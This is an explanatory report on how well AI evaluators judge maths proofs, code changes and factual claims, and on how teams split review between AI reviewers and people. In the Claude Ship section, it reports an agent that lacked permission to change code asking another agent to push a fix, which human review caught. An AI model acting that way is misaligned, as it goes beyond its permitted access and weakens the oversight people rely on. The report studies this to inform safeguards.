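Ospanov and colleagues improved some models' grading by having them argue for each possible mark from 0 to 7 and then repeatedly compare the arguments, spending more effort on the most promising marks. Gemini 3 Pro's kappa, a measure of agreement, rose from 0.45 to 0.63. The method needs a reference solution, so it works for exams but not for new theorems.

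With only 48 solutions to six problems, small gaps between models mean little. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. A mark out of 7 combines a judgment of whether the proof is correct with a judgment of how many points to deduct for each flaw. Experts can reasonably differ on the deductions, which depend on their values. Ospanov and colleagues cite agreement of about 90% between people who only had to grade competition proofs as pass or fail.

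### Newer models

Newer models have probably narrowed the gap, but the results are mixed. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (October 2026) found that its evaluation procedure cut false acceptances of prose proofs by a factor of up to 2.5 with the model Luna-6, but it increased false rejections and did not improve overall agreement with people. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that the best cheap open-weight judges agreed with people on pass or fail about as well as frontier judges, at 1% to 10% of the cost. Requiring every judge on a panel to pass a proof made the panel's passes more trustworthy, but fewer good proofs passed.

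Judging a proof may be even harder when it appears in a research discussion. *CrowdMath* (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to label each of 275 posts from online research discussions as a finished result, progress, an error or the discovery of an error. The models scored between 0.33 and 0.42 on a measure that averages performance across the four labels, where 1 is perfect. Most tended to label finished proofs as mere progress.

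### Research mathematics and OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results and include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem in theoretical computer science. Mathematicians have not yet confirmed the proof.

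Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. Lean's kernel has verified the logic of these, so experts can concentrate on checking the statements and definitions. That can still be a lot of work, because a result at the edge of a field may rest on definitions that nobody had formalised before, and a mistake in a definition is as damaging as a mis-stated theorem.

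For the other 58%, experts have to read the arguments or wait for a formal proof. The day after the release, OpenAI removed three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others, which is why Techno-Science counts 719. The quick discovery of the error is encouraging, but a famous claim attracts many readers, and most of the manuscripts will not get that attention.

An AI evaluator's approval is not yet enough to establish that a mathematical argument is correct. Son and colleagues cite a 2025 report in which researchers used ChatGPT on an open question in optimisation and found that about 80% of its arguments were wrong. Suppose an evaluator with GPT-5.2 Pro's error rates on coursework screened 100 such arguments. It would pass about 30 of the 80 wrong ones and 18 of the 20 right ones, so most of the arguments it passed would be wrong. But it would reject about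 50 wrong arguments and only 2 right ones, so it would be useful for deciding what an expert should read first. These numbers are only an illustration, because error rates may well be higher on research problems than on coursework, and OpenAI's newest model may produce far fewer wrong arguments than ChatGPT did in 2025.

Checking a proof with a kernel, or an answer against a key, cannot establish whether a result is new or important. OpenAI says an unreleased model has solved 372 maths problems. It consulted the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, which has not endorsed the findings. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that the group called the release the start of a process and said people still need time to understand the work and fit it into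 existing knowledge.

### What to delegate

| Question | Who should decide | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Does a final answer match the key? | A program or an AI evaluator | Someone audits a sample and the key |
| Is a formal proof valid? | The proof checker | Someone looks at the list of assumptions |
| Does a formal statement say what its author meant? | An expert | An AI can flag likely mismatches |
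| Is a student's practice proof sound? | An AI evaluator, as advice | The student can ask a teacher |
| What mark does an exam or contest proof deserve? | An expert | An AI can search for errors first |
| Is a new result in prose correct? | Experts, or a proof checker once someone formalises it | An AI can help decide what to read first |
| Is a new result original or important? | Experts | An AI can search for earlier work |

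Practice work suits an AI evaluator because a wrong verdict does little harm and its comments can be more useful than its marks. Mahinpei and colleagues asked 13 other teaching assistants to rank anonymous feedback on student proofs. On proofs with feedback from a graduate assistant, an undergraduate assistant and the AI, the AI's feedback came first in 28 of 81 rankings and the graduate assistants' in 25. The rankers found the AI's feedback most useful on proofs with serious errors and too wordy on proofs that were already correct.

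*AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) shows a workable way to split the grading of contest proofs between AI and humans. It tested five models on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad and gave full marks only to complete arguments. A frontier model other than the one that wrote the proof audited each attempt, and three past medallists then reviewed the audits. The AI's verdict was never final, but the medallists could start from its list of suspected gaps.

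## How should code review be split between AI reviewers and people?

Running a program checks it somewhat as a proof checker checks a proof, but only on the cases someone thought to try, and reviewers must also judge things that no run can settle. For now, ordinary programs should settle whatever can be checked mechanically, AI reviewers should look for faults and hold up bad changes, and people should judge purpose and design and decide on anything risky. AI reviewers can also approve changes on their own where a mistake would do little harm and be easy to undo.

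### What a reviewer has to decide

A programmer or an AI agent edits a separate copy of the shared code, then opens a pull request, which shows the lines added and removed. Automated tests run, reviewers comment, and the author revises. Once the request has the approvals the project requires, someone merges it into the shared code. If it causes trouble later, the team can revert, or undo, the merge. GitLab calls pull requests "merge requests".

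A reviewer must answer five questions about a code change. The table orders them from the one machines come closest to settling to the one that depends most on people.

| Question | What a program can settle | What an AI reviewer can add | What needs a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it run? | Whether it builds and passes its tests | The likely cause of a failure | Very little |
| Is it secure? | Known dangerous patterns, exposed passwords | Less obvious ways to attack it | How much risk to accept |
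| Does it do what was meant? | Whether it gives the results the tests expect | Mismatches with a written description | Whether the description and the tests match the need |
| Does it fit the system? | Formatting, banned components | Conflicts with nearby code and written standards | Effects on other systems, the direction of the design |
| Should it exist at all? | Nothing | Existing code that already does the job | Whether it is worth building and maintaining |

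For the questions further down the table, the code contains less of the information a reviewer needs. Whether a change is worth making depends on what the company wants, what else its engineers could be doing and who will maintain the result. An AI reviewer can use this information only if someone writes it down.

Reading a team's written plan can help an AI reviewer catch faults, as a teaching example in Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* shows. A new panel on an insurance claims page fetches its data every time the page redraws. The changed lines look fine, but the plan requires the panel to keep a stored copy because the claims system accepts only 50 requests a second. The AI reviewer flags the fault because it has read the plan, which a person looking only at the changed lines would probably not have open.

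### Why passing tests is not enough

A test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Suppose a shop gives 10% off orders of £50 or more, and the tests try orders of £40 and £60. Code that gives the discount only *above* £50 passes both tests but overcharges everyone who spends exactly £50. If the same AI wrote the code and the tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding, much as an AI that writes both a formal statement and its proof can prove the wrong thing.

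Tests can also be wrong after people have checked them. SWE-bench Verified, long the standard benchmark for AI coding, gives a model a real problem report from an open-source project and uses tests to decide whether the model's fix works. Engineers had screened its 500 problems in advance. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests, which rejected correct solutions. For instance, a test might require a function name that the problem report never mentions.

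OpenAI picked problems that models were failing, so the 59.4% does not describe the whole benchmark. If the tests for every other problem were sound, about 16% of the 500 problems would have flawed tests. The flawed tests also rejected correct code, whereas a team about to merge a change worries more about tests that accept bad code. But OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so a model might pass by remembering the fix. In both cases, a clear pass or fail did not show whether the model could write code that did what was intended. Most projects' tests get far less scrutiny than those of a famous benchmark.

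### People now read a smaller share of the code

The best evidence on how companies have responded comes from a single firm. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

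| Share of pull requests with | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review that includes a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| A human approval without any comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. Almost all the drop in human coverage was in reviews with written comments. The typical reviewer still wrote about three of these a month but approved twice as many changes without comment. Those approvals may or may not follow careful reading. If people are approving changes without reading them, the 68% overstates how much human review is left.

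Quality did not visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it doesn't show much more. Reverts miss faults that nobody has found yet and code that works today but will be hard to change later. The company may also have applied its AI label mostly to safer changes. Its unlimited AI budgets and many new projects also made it a favourable place to try this.

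The company handed over the work because it ran short of human attention, without first establishing that AI reviewers were good enough. IT Brew's *Why developer review requires a hybrid strategy* reports the same fall from 89% to 68% and quotes Darren Meyer, a security researcher at Checkmarx, who blames pressure from the market, managers and investors to ship faster.

Open-source projects, where volunteers often review strangers' code, show a similar drift. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by people working with AI closed without any explicit review. Contributors who did not own the code they were changing made 67.5% of these requests, and theirs were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those of core members. When people worked without AI, non-owners' changes took longer than core members', as one would expect.

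### What AI reviewers notice

AI reviewers mostly look for faults and possible improvements in the code itself. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) collected 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects on GitHub, dating from 2022 to November 2025, each about a particular block of changed lines. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to sort the opening comments into nine kinds. On a sample of 383 comments, its labels agreed well with one researcher's (a kappa of 0.85).

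Over 95% of the AI reviewers' comments pointed out a defect or suggested a code improvement. People did both, but they also asked why the author had done something, discussed what the tests should cover and explained how the project worked. Those comments help a team judge whether a change does what was intended and fits the system, and some teach the author something. A team that replaces its human reviewers loses this discussion as well as their search for bugs.

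In one study, developers adopted 56.5% of the code suggestions made by people and 16.6% of those made by AI reviewers. The adopted AI suggestions were also associated with larger increases in the size and complexity of the code. Developers may have ignored some good AI suggestions, since a program is easier to ignore than a colleague, but somebody still has to read the suggestions that aren't adopted. The AI reviewers in the study are at least a year old.

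The study has very little data on AI reviews of AI-written code, which is now the most common kind of review at the company He and colleagues followed. Only 928 of the conversations were of this kind, and in 94% of them the agent was reviewing its own code. This is too little data to show how often a reviewer that shares the author's blind spots misses the author's mistakes.

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Ferdous and colleagues, 2026) compares the outcomes of 2,456 pull requests under different reviewers, in projects with AI-generated code. All the requests had received comments but no formal approval or rejection. Where only people commented, projects merged 68.4% of 1,176 requests and closed 21.6% without merging. Where only AI reviewers commented, they merged 45.2% of 281 requests and closed 34.9% without merging.

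The researchers recommend that AI reviewers support people rather than replace them, but the lower merge rate of requests that only AI reviewed doesn't prove that AI reviews are worse. A change may get only an AI comment, and then be abandoned, because no maintainer cares about it. A strict reviewer that stopped bad changes would also lower the merge rate. The researchers' explanation is noise in the AI comments. In 59 of the 98 abandoned requests that only AI had reviewed, fewer than a third of the comments raised anything important, such as a crash, a security hole or a design problem. But they found the important comments mainly by searching for keywords, and they didn't count the noise in the AI-reviewed requests that projects merged, so the figures can't show that noise led to the abandonment.

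### Cloudflare's reviewer

In both of those GitHub studies the AI reviewers mostly gave advice. Some companies now let them do more. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a system at Cloudflare, a company that runs network and security services for websites, that approves some merge requests and blocks others. It works like this:

1. A program sorts each request by risk. A change of up to 10 lines gets two AI agents, and one of up to 100 lines gets four. Anything larger, or anything that touches security-related files, gets at least seven.
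2. Each specialist agent looks for one type of problem, such as security or performance. Its instructions also list what to ignore, because early versions buried developers in vague warnings.
3. A coordinator, which for larger changes is a stronger model, removes duplicates, checks doubtful findings against the code and drops the weak ones.
4. The coordinator gives a verdict according to a fixed rubric.

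The rubric favours approval. A request with only suggestions, or with a few warnings that pose no danger to live systems, passes with comments. If several warnings together suggest a pattern of risk, the system withdraws any earlier approval. A single critical finding blocks the merge. A human reviewer can override the system by commenting "break glass".

Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, the system reviewed 48,095 merge requests, usually more than once each, at an average of $1.19 per review, or about $3.25 per request. People used the override on 288 requests, or 0.6%. Cloudflare is proudest of this number, but it isn't an error rate. The 0.6% is a share of all requests, including the many that the system never blocked, and a developer may find it quicker to satisfy a mistaken objection than to argue with it. It also excludes bad changes that the system approved, since nobody needs to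 override an approval.

Cloudflare says the AI review system does not replace human review, at least with today's models. The AI reviewers struggle to tell whether a change takes the design in the right direction. They can notice that a change alters how other programs must communicate with a service, but can't confirm that all of those programs have been updated. They also miss some bugs that appear only when two operations happen with particular timing, which tests can miss too.

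Cloudflare also sets the AI reviewer's authority rule by rule. According to its August 2026 post, the reviewer only makes a recommendation when code breaches a standard that is approved but not yet enforced. Once the company starts enforcing the standard, the reviewer withholds approval or blocks the request if the code breaches anything marked as a "must". The reviewer had flagged close to 230,000 breaches that year, and almost 16,000 of them, about 7%, had held up an approval. People write the standards and decide when each one becomes binding, so the AI only has to judge whether the code complies.

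### Claude Ship and its policy file

Anthropic sells a version of this arrangement to other companies as Claude Ship, which it announced on 23 November 2026, according to CIOL's *Anthropic's Claude Ship Takes On The Work*. One agent, Code Review, looks for problems. Another, PR Steward, fixes them along with failed tests, but cannot approve or merge anything. A third, Claude Approvals, decides whether a change still needs a person.

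Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes a policy file in which the team sets, for each part of the code, how many people must approve a change and whether Claude may approve it. For each pull request, the agent finds every rule that applies, takes the strictest and counts the approvals so far. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) points out that if the team also turns on GitHub's automatic merging, a change can go from proposal to shared code without human involvement.

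Anthropic sorts its own changes into tiers, which Spargo (2026), in *Anthropic launches Claude Ship to let AI agents approve code*, describes:

| Type of change | Human approvals |
|---|---|
| Written instructions, once automated checks pass | May need none |
| Ordinary product changes | May need one |
| The highest-risk changes | May need two |

Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that some of the company's codebases always need human approval. Clinton adds that people check a sample of the automated approvals, weighted towards the riskier ones.

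With a policy file, people judge the rules for all changes instead of judging each change, so the rules need protection. Claude Approvals reads the policy from the main copy of the code, so a pull request cannot loosen the policy that applies to it. According to *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026), the command developers use to submit their work won't commit changes to files that set rules, so developers have to commit those changes themselves.

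Anthropic advises most customers to begin in observe-only mode, in which the agent reports what it would have decided but approves nothing. That is a sensible first stage, but it has pitfalls. ryanvale (2026), in *Claude Approvals 的 observe 模式，不等於零副作用*, a developer's post on a Taiwanese technology site, explains that the check usually ends as "neutral" in this mode, and GitHub treats neutral as a pass. A green mark may therefore mean only that the agent ran in observe-only mode. Adding a policy file can also switch off automatic AI review for changes that the policy fully covers, unless a rule asks for that review. The policy also can't take test results into account, so a team has to require passing tests separately in GitHub.

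Anthropic reports that its Claude Code team merged more than twice as many pull requests in September as in June, while the share it reverted fell by more than 40%. Nobody outside the company has checked these figures. Even if they are right, the number of reverted changes could have risen. If merges exactly doubled and the reverted share fell by exactly 40%, there would be 20% more reverted changes. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* notes that AI review was only one layer of the team's process. The lower revert rate may therefore have come from something else.

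ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* reports Anthropic's warning that Claude Ship "may miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues". Clinton estimates that Anthropic's automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website. Those bugs are a hard test because they had all slipped past whatever review existed at the time, but the new checks would still have missed about two-thirds of them.

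Clinton also describes an AI agent that investigated failures and had no permission to change code. After a model upgrade, it asked another Claude agent, which did have permission, to push a fix. A human review step caught the attempt. Anthropic concluded that it should limit what agents can reach and do, and not rely on the instructions it gives them. Required human approval is one such limit, provided that the AI can't supply the approval itself. GitHub can count a bot's approval, including Copilot's, so Anthropic advises teams to require approval from the code's named owners.

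### A worked split: retrying a card payment

Suppose an online shop's payments service sends a request to a bank each time a customer pays by card. Sometimes the bank doesn't answer within 10 seconds, and the shop loses the sale. An AI agent opens a pull request that makes the service try up to three times. The pull request changes 80 lines and adds tests, all of which pass.

Programs can determine whether the code runs. If it doesn't build or a test fails, the pull request goes back to the agent, and no person needs to look at it yet.

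A program, an AI reviewer and a person should each check security. For example, a scanner finds no exposed passwords, but the AI reviewer notices that a new error message writes the customer's full card number into a log that many employees can read. It blocks the change until the agent removes the number. A security engineer still reads the final version, because a leak of card numbers could go unnoticed for months and nobody could undo it.

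The tests leave out a case that determines whether the change does what was meant. They simulate a bank that never received the first request. But the bank may have taken the money and its reply may have been lost, in which case a second attempt charges the customer twice. An AI reviewer has a good chance of spotting this because it is a well-known fault with a standard remedy. The remedy is to send the same reference number with every attempt, so that the bank ignores repeats. The engineer who owns the payments service then confirms that the shop would rather lose a sale than charge someone twice, and that a new test covers the lost reply.

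The problem of fit lies outside the payments code. Three attempts can take 30 seconds, but the checkout page, which another team keeps in a separate repository, stops waiting after 15 and shows a message that the payment failed. If the customer presses the button again, that starts a new payment with a new reference number, so the bank can't recognise it as a repeat and may charge the card twice. An AI reviewer can't find this fault from the payments repository alone. It might with access to both, but an engineer from the checkout team has to decide how long customers should wait and what the page should show them meanwhile.

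The owner of the payments service should decide whether to make the change at all. Perhaps one payment in 5,000 times out, and emailing those customers a link to pay again would be simpler. The AI can count the timeouts and check whether the bank's software already handles retries, but the owner has to weigh the lost sales against adding more code that can move money.

| Reviewer | Can block the change | Can approve it |
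|---|---|---|
| Tests and scanners | Yes | No |
| AI reviewer | Yes, for a critical finding, and the service's owner can override it | No |
| Owner of the payments service | Yes | Yes, and the change needs this approval |
| Security engineer | Yes | Yes, and the change needs this approval |
| Checkout engineer | Yes | Yes, for the waiting time |

The same shop could let an AI reviewer approve a spelling correction on the payments help page by itself, while someone audits a sample of such approvals. The shop's policy should depend on what the code controls, and require a person to review any change to the files that decide when a card is charged. The number of changed lines is a poor guide, because raising the limit from three attempts to 300 changes only one line but could flood the bank with requests on a busy afternoon.

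## Can AI evaluators settle factual claims?

How far an AI evaluator can settle a factual claim depends largely on what it compares the claim with. Engineers can run a program to see whether it works, but a factual claim has to be checked against something else.

| Kind of claim | Example | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable against a supplied document | "The contract allows 30 days to cancel" | The contract |
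| Checkable against public sources | "Calling an ambulance in Japan is free" | A reliable page that is current on the date in question |
| Checkable with expert knowledge | "This diet is safe for a patient with diabetes and kidney disease" | Clinical guidelines, and the skill to apply them to one patient |
| Not yet checkable | "Inflation will be below 2% next year" | Nothing so far |

One sentence can contain two kinds of claim. "The central bank expects inflation below 2% next year" is a claim about the bank's published forecast, which anyone can look up, but it also suggests that inflation will be below 2%. An evaluator that marks the sentence as supported has confirmed only the first claim.

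### How an automated fact-checker works

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so most automated fact-checkers judge it one claim at a time. Suppose a chatbot writes, "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes in physics." A typical checker works like this:

1. A model splits the answer into short claims with one piece of information each: Curie was born in Warsaw, Curie was born in 1867, Curie won two Nobel Prizes, and both of Curie's prizes were in physics. It replaces words such as "she" with names so that each claim makes sense alone.
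2. The checker turns each claim into a search query and collects passages from Wikipedia or the web.
3. A model reads the passages and marks each claim as supported or not. Some checkers have a third label for claims that the evidence doesn't settle.
4. A program combines the marks, usually into the share of claims that the evidence supports.

Curie's second prize was in chemistry, so three of the four claims are true and the answer scores 75%.

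Researchers call this score factual precision. It doesn't measure how much an answer tells the reader, so a model can raise its score by saying less. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, compared five ways of training a model to be more factual. The model with the highest precision on biographies averaged 0.6 claims per biography. Some checkers therefore also count the supported claims in an answer, up to a target number.

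*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to AI-written biographies, with Wikipedia as the source. People checked the biographies first, at about $4 each, and found support for 58% of the claims in ChatGPT's. The best automated versions estimated the percentage of supported claims to within 2 points. Their error on single claims was higher, but wrongly passed claims cancelled out wrongly failed ones in the overall score. ChatGPT judged single claims better than a smaller model did, but the smaller model often came closer to the right overall score because its mistakes went in both directions. The method was therefore better suited to ranking models than to deciding whether a particular sentence was true.

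SAFE, from 2024, extended the method to other subjects by running repeated Google searches for each claim. It also tried to discard claims irrelevant to the question, but critics said this filter removed checkable claims too. VeriScore, also from 2024, omits the filter and extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute.

### How often the checkers are right

AI evaluators check facts best when they are given the text that settles the claim. *Right Answers, Wrong States* (2026) had GPT-4o and two people decide whether a text supported a given fact. GPT-4o agreed with one of the people 88% of the time (kappa 0.76), and the two people agreed with each other 92% of the time (kappa 0.84).

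Checking a claim is harder when the evaluator must also find the text to check it against. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,913 claims from AI answers to questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media. Three professional annotators checked each claim, at about $7.50 per claim. Six models then labelled the checkable claims as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The table gives average scores across the three labels for three of the models, where 1 is perfect.

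| What the model had, besides the claim and its date | GPT-5.1 | Sonnet 5 | Llama-3.1-Swallow, a small open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| The passage the annotators relied on | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| A long stretch of the page around that passage | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Excerpts from up to ten pages | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.52 |

The two commercial models lost little when they had to choose among pages. But the researchers made sure the excerpts included the annotators' passage, which a real search can't guarantee. With the long stretch of the page, plain accuracy was about 74% for GPT-5.1 and 75% for Anthropic's Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 was right on 77% of supplementary claims but only 67% of the claims that directly answered the question, the ones a reader most needs to be right.

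*Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) tested models on 61,500 previously fact-checked claims in 30 languages and found significant weaknesses in underrepresented languages.

VeriScore's rejections were also less reliable than its acceptances. Two members of Amatya's team labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. VeriScore matched their consensus on 84% of the claims, while the two researchers matched each other on 78%. On the claims where the researchers agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. If it had accepted and rejected equal numbers of those claims, its false acceptance rate would be about 4% and its false rejection rate about 27%. A rejection from such a checker often means only that it found no support, so someone should look again before deleting the sentence.

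Search snippets are much less useful for checking research reports, where the evidence may be spread across several papers. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested checkers on claims from AI-written reports that answered specialist research questions. SAFE was 55.9% accurate and accepted only 41% of the supported claims. Their own checker, DeepFact-Eval, reads the whole report for context, searches for relevant documents, generates follow-up questions about the details each claim depends on, and searches again if it finds too little evidence. It was 83.4% accurate with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5.

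The comparison may favor DeepFact-Eval, because the researchers had used its objections to revise the benchmark's answers. DeepFact-Eval is also expensive. With GPT-4.1, it cost $1.16 per claim, or about $350 for a report with 300 claims. Checking claims in groups of five lowered the cost to $0.30 per claim but reduced accuracy to 77.9%.

### Where the method fails

An article can mislead readers even when every statement in it is true. Suppose it says, "The council installed speed cameras in March. By June, accidents had fallen by a third." If both statements are true, a checker would give the article 100%. Readers will conclude that the cameras prevented accidents, although the cause may have been a closed road. The method doesn't check that conclusion because the article never states it. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) gives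 the example of a sentence that would lead readers to infer that John broke up with Marilyn because of a fight. If he had decided to break up before the fight, the sentence is misleading even though it contradicts no fact.

Omissions can also mislead. Min and colleagues show a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate in what it includes. It says she lost her place in the line of succession but never explains how she regained it and became queen.

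Splitting a claim into smaller ones can change whether it is true. "The drug reduces deaths in patients over 65" might become "the drug reduces deaths", a much broader claim. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion that guarantees splitting preserves truth, and mixed evidence on whether splitting helps.

Giving the checker the whole answer as context can make it accept claims too readily. When Niwa and colleagues added the question and the full answer to the deciding passage, one small Japanese model marked 93% of claims as supported, up from 54%. It seems to have treated the answer as evidence for the claims in it. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 did much better, so a team using a strong model could also ask it what a reader would conclude from the whole answer, then check that conclusion as a separate claim.

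An AI evaluator that relies on a source will repeat its mistakes. Min and colleagues found a Wikipedia article which stated that a film had won its director "various" awards for a debut, while a table in the same article listed only one. Huang and colleagues note that the paper a report cites may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked, so a claim can match its citation and still misrepresent the field.

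The choice of sources can matter more than the choice of model. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article rather than the web, precision fell by about 20 points for the models that wrote long answers. Niwa and colleagues chose their sources beforehand, using a list of 1,397 web domains that belong mainly to government bodies, universities, newspapers and companies. The list keeps out anonymous blogs, but a company's website is a weak source on the safety of its own products, so somebody still has to decide which sources count for which claims.

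An evaluator working from memory may also invent its evidence. *CANDY* (2025), a benchmark of Chinese misinformation, describes a model that endorsed a false rumour and fabricated official verification for it. An evaluator should therefore quote the passage it relies on, so that a program can confirm the passage appears in the source.

An AI evaluator can't settle a claim when the available evidence neither supports nor refutes it. This was true of 29% of the claims in Niwa and colleagues' benchmark, and another 9% were opinions or other statements that nobody could check. Failed searches were rarely the reason, since all but two claims had at least one candidate page. A checker with only two labels has to call these claims unsupported, which groups true but obscure facts with falsehoods. Even a claim with a source may hold only for a time. Answers to 46% of the benchmark's questions could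 change, for instance when a company changed its policy. A useful verdict therefore needs a third label for claims the evidence doesn't settle, and a date.

### Claims that take expertise

People and AI judges agree less often when the verdict depends on professional knowledge. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to choose the better of two AI answers to each of 25 questions in their field. GPT-4 and people without special training judged the same pairs.

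| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4, told to act as an expert, with experts | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 with lay people | 80% | 80% |

If chance agreement is 50%, the kappa between GPT-4 and the experts is about 0.28 in dietetics and 0.20 in mental health, compared with 0.50 and 0.44 among the experts themselves. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement with them by four percentage points, or one question out of 25.

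The reasons people gave are more informative than the percentages. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told someone what condition they probably had based on a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 often missed this kind of harm. It also tended to equate clarity with detail, whereas the experts wanted clients to get short answers they could follow. GPT-4 agreed more with lay people than with experts, as did the models in JUDGE-BENCH.

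The study is mainly about which answer is better overall, and an expert may choose a kinder answer over an equally accurate one. On the questions about accuracy alone, GPT-4 agreed with the psychologists 80% of the time and with the dietitians 56%, but each figure is based on only about ten questions. GPT-4 is also several generations old.

More recent results in expert fields are still mixed. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) compared VeriScore's verdicts on scientific claims with those of people who had degrees in the field. They agreed 69% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.27, and these figures may overstate agreement because the people worked mainly from search results VeriScore had found. In law, *BenGER*'s judge compared well with human reviewers on human-written solutions but not on AI-written ones. Medical evaluators often use rubrics that assign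 points to facts, so their scores also depend on how much weight the rubric's writers gave each fact.

### When the person is the weaker judge

Expert verdicts are not necessarily better than those of AI evaluators. Huang and colleagues had specialists check claims in AI-written reports on research questions from their own fields, in which each had published at least one peer-reviewed paper as first author. The researchers hid claims with known answers among the rest, and the specialists judged only 60.8% of these correctly. About four in five of the hidden claims contained a planted error, so this figure mostly reflects how often specialists miss mistakes in long reports. They may do better on ordinary claims.

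The specialists improved when they reviewed an AI checker's verdict and evidence instead of starting from nothing. After the first such round, their accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4%, while the AI's own accuracy was about 73%. The researchers' breakdown shows where the gain came from:

- Where the specialist had been wrong and the AI right, the specialist switched to the right verdict in 80% of cases.
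- Where the specialist had been right and the AI wrong, the specialist gave way in about 17% of cases.
- Where both had been wrong, which happened on 11% of the claims, no specialist found the right verdict.

After two more rounds with stronger checkers, accuracy reached 90.9%. Some of that gain may come from rechecking the same claims. The last group in the breakdown illustrates that reviewing an AI's verdict mainly helps with errors that either the AI or the reviewer has already noticed.

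A confident tone can also make an answer seem more accurate to non-specialists. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) cites research showing that an answer's assertiveness skews how many factual errors people perceive in it. On pairs of long factual answers, its AI judges with a search tool agreed with the known right choice more often than human annotators did. For fact-checking, access to evidence matters more than whether the judge is a person or an AI, and people without time to look anything up do it poorly.

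An AI evaluator with search is therefore the better choice for checking names, dates, quotations and figures in bulk, with someone auditing a sample of its verdicts that includes claims it accepted. An ordinary program is better still for some figures. *SoK* describes VeriFin, which compares financial claims with companies' filed data and passes the arithmetic to a logic solver. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the alternatives accepted between 6 and 92.

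### Which verdicts still need a specialist

A specialist should judge how a general fact applies to a particular person. An AI evaluator can confirm that a guideline recommends a drug for high blood pressure, but a clinician should judge whether the drug is safe for a pregnant patient who takes two other medicines, because an error could be irreversible. Likewise, a lawyer should judge whether a clause in a particular tenant's lease is enforceable. The AI can collect the relevant passages first, since the DeepFact results suggest that specialists work better when they have such passages.

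Conflicting evidence also needs a specialist, who can recognise that one trial was too small or that a widely cited result failed to replicate, and who may conclude that the question is open. Huang and colleagues note that their checker reviews existing literature and can't run experiments, so it can't judge claims that the literature doesn't address. Specialists can't settle those claims from the literature either, but they can explain what evidence would settle them.

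Public verdicts on what somebody has said also need a professional fact-checker, because they often depend on what a statement implies and can damage a reputation. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026), a research competition in automated fact-checking, notes that professionals also publish articles explaining how the facts lead to the verdict. AI-written versions are considerably worse, mainly because they fail to build a coherent argument from the evidence. More than 400 organisations do this work worldwide, and according to *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* they publish only about 110,000 fact-checks a year. AI evaluators could help them most by finding claims worth checking and gathering the evidence.

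A forecast cannot be judged right or wrong until its date arrives. Before then, an AI evaluator can check the figures the forecast starts from and whether the forecaster's earlier predictions came true about as often as the forecaster said they would.

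## Can AI evaluators judge writing quality, tone and helpfulness?

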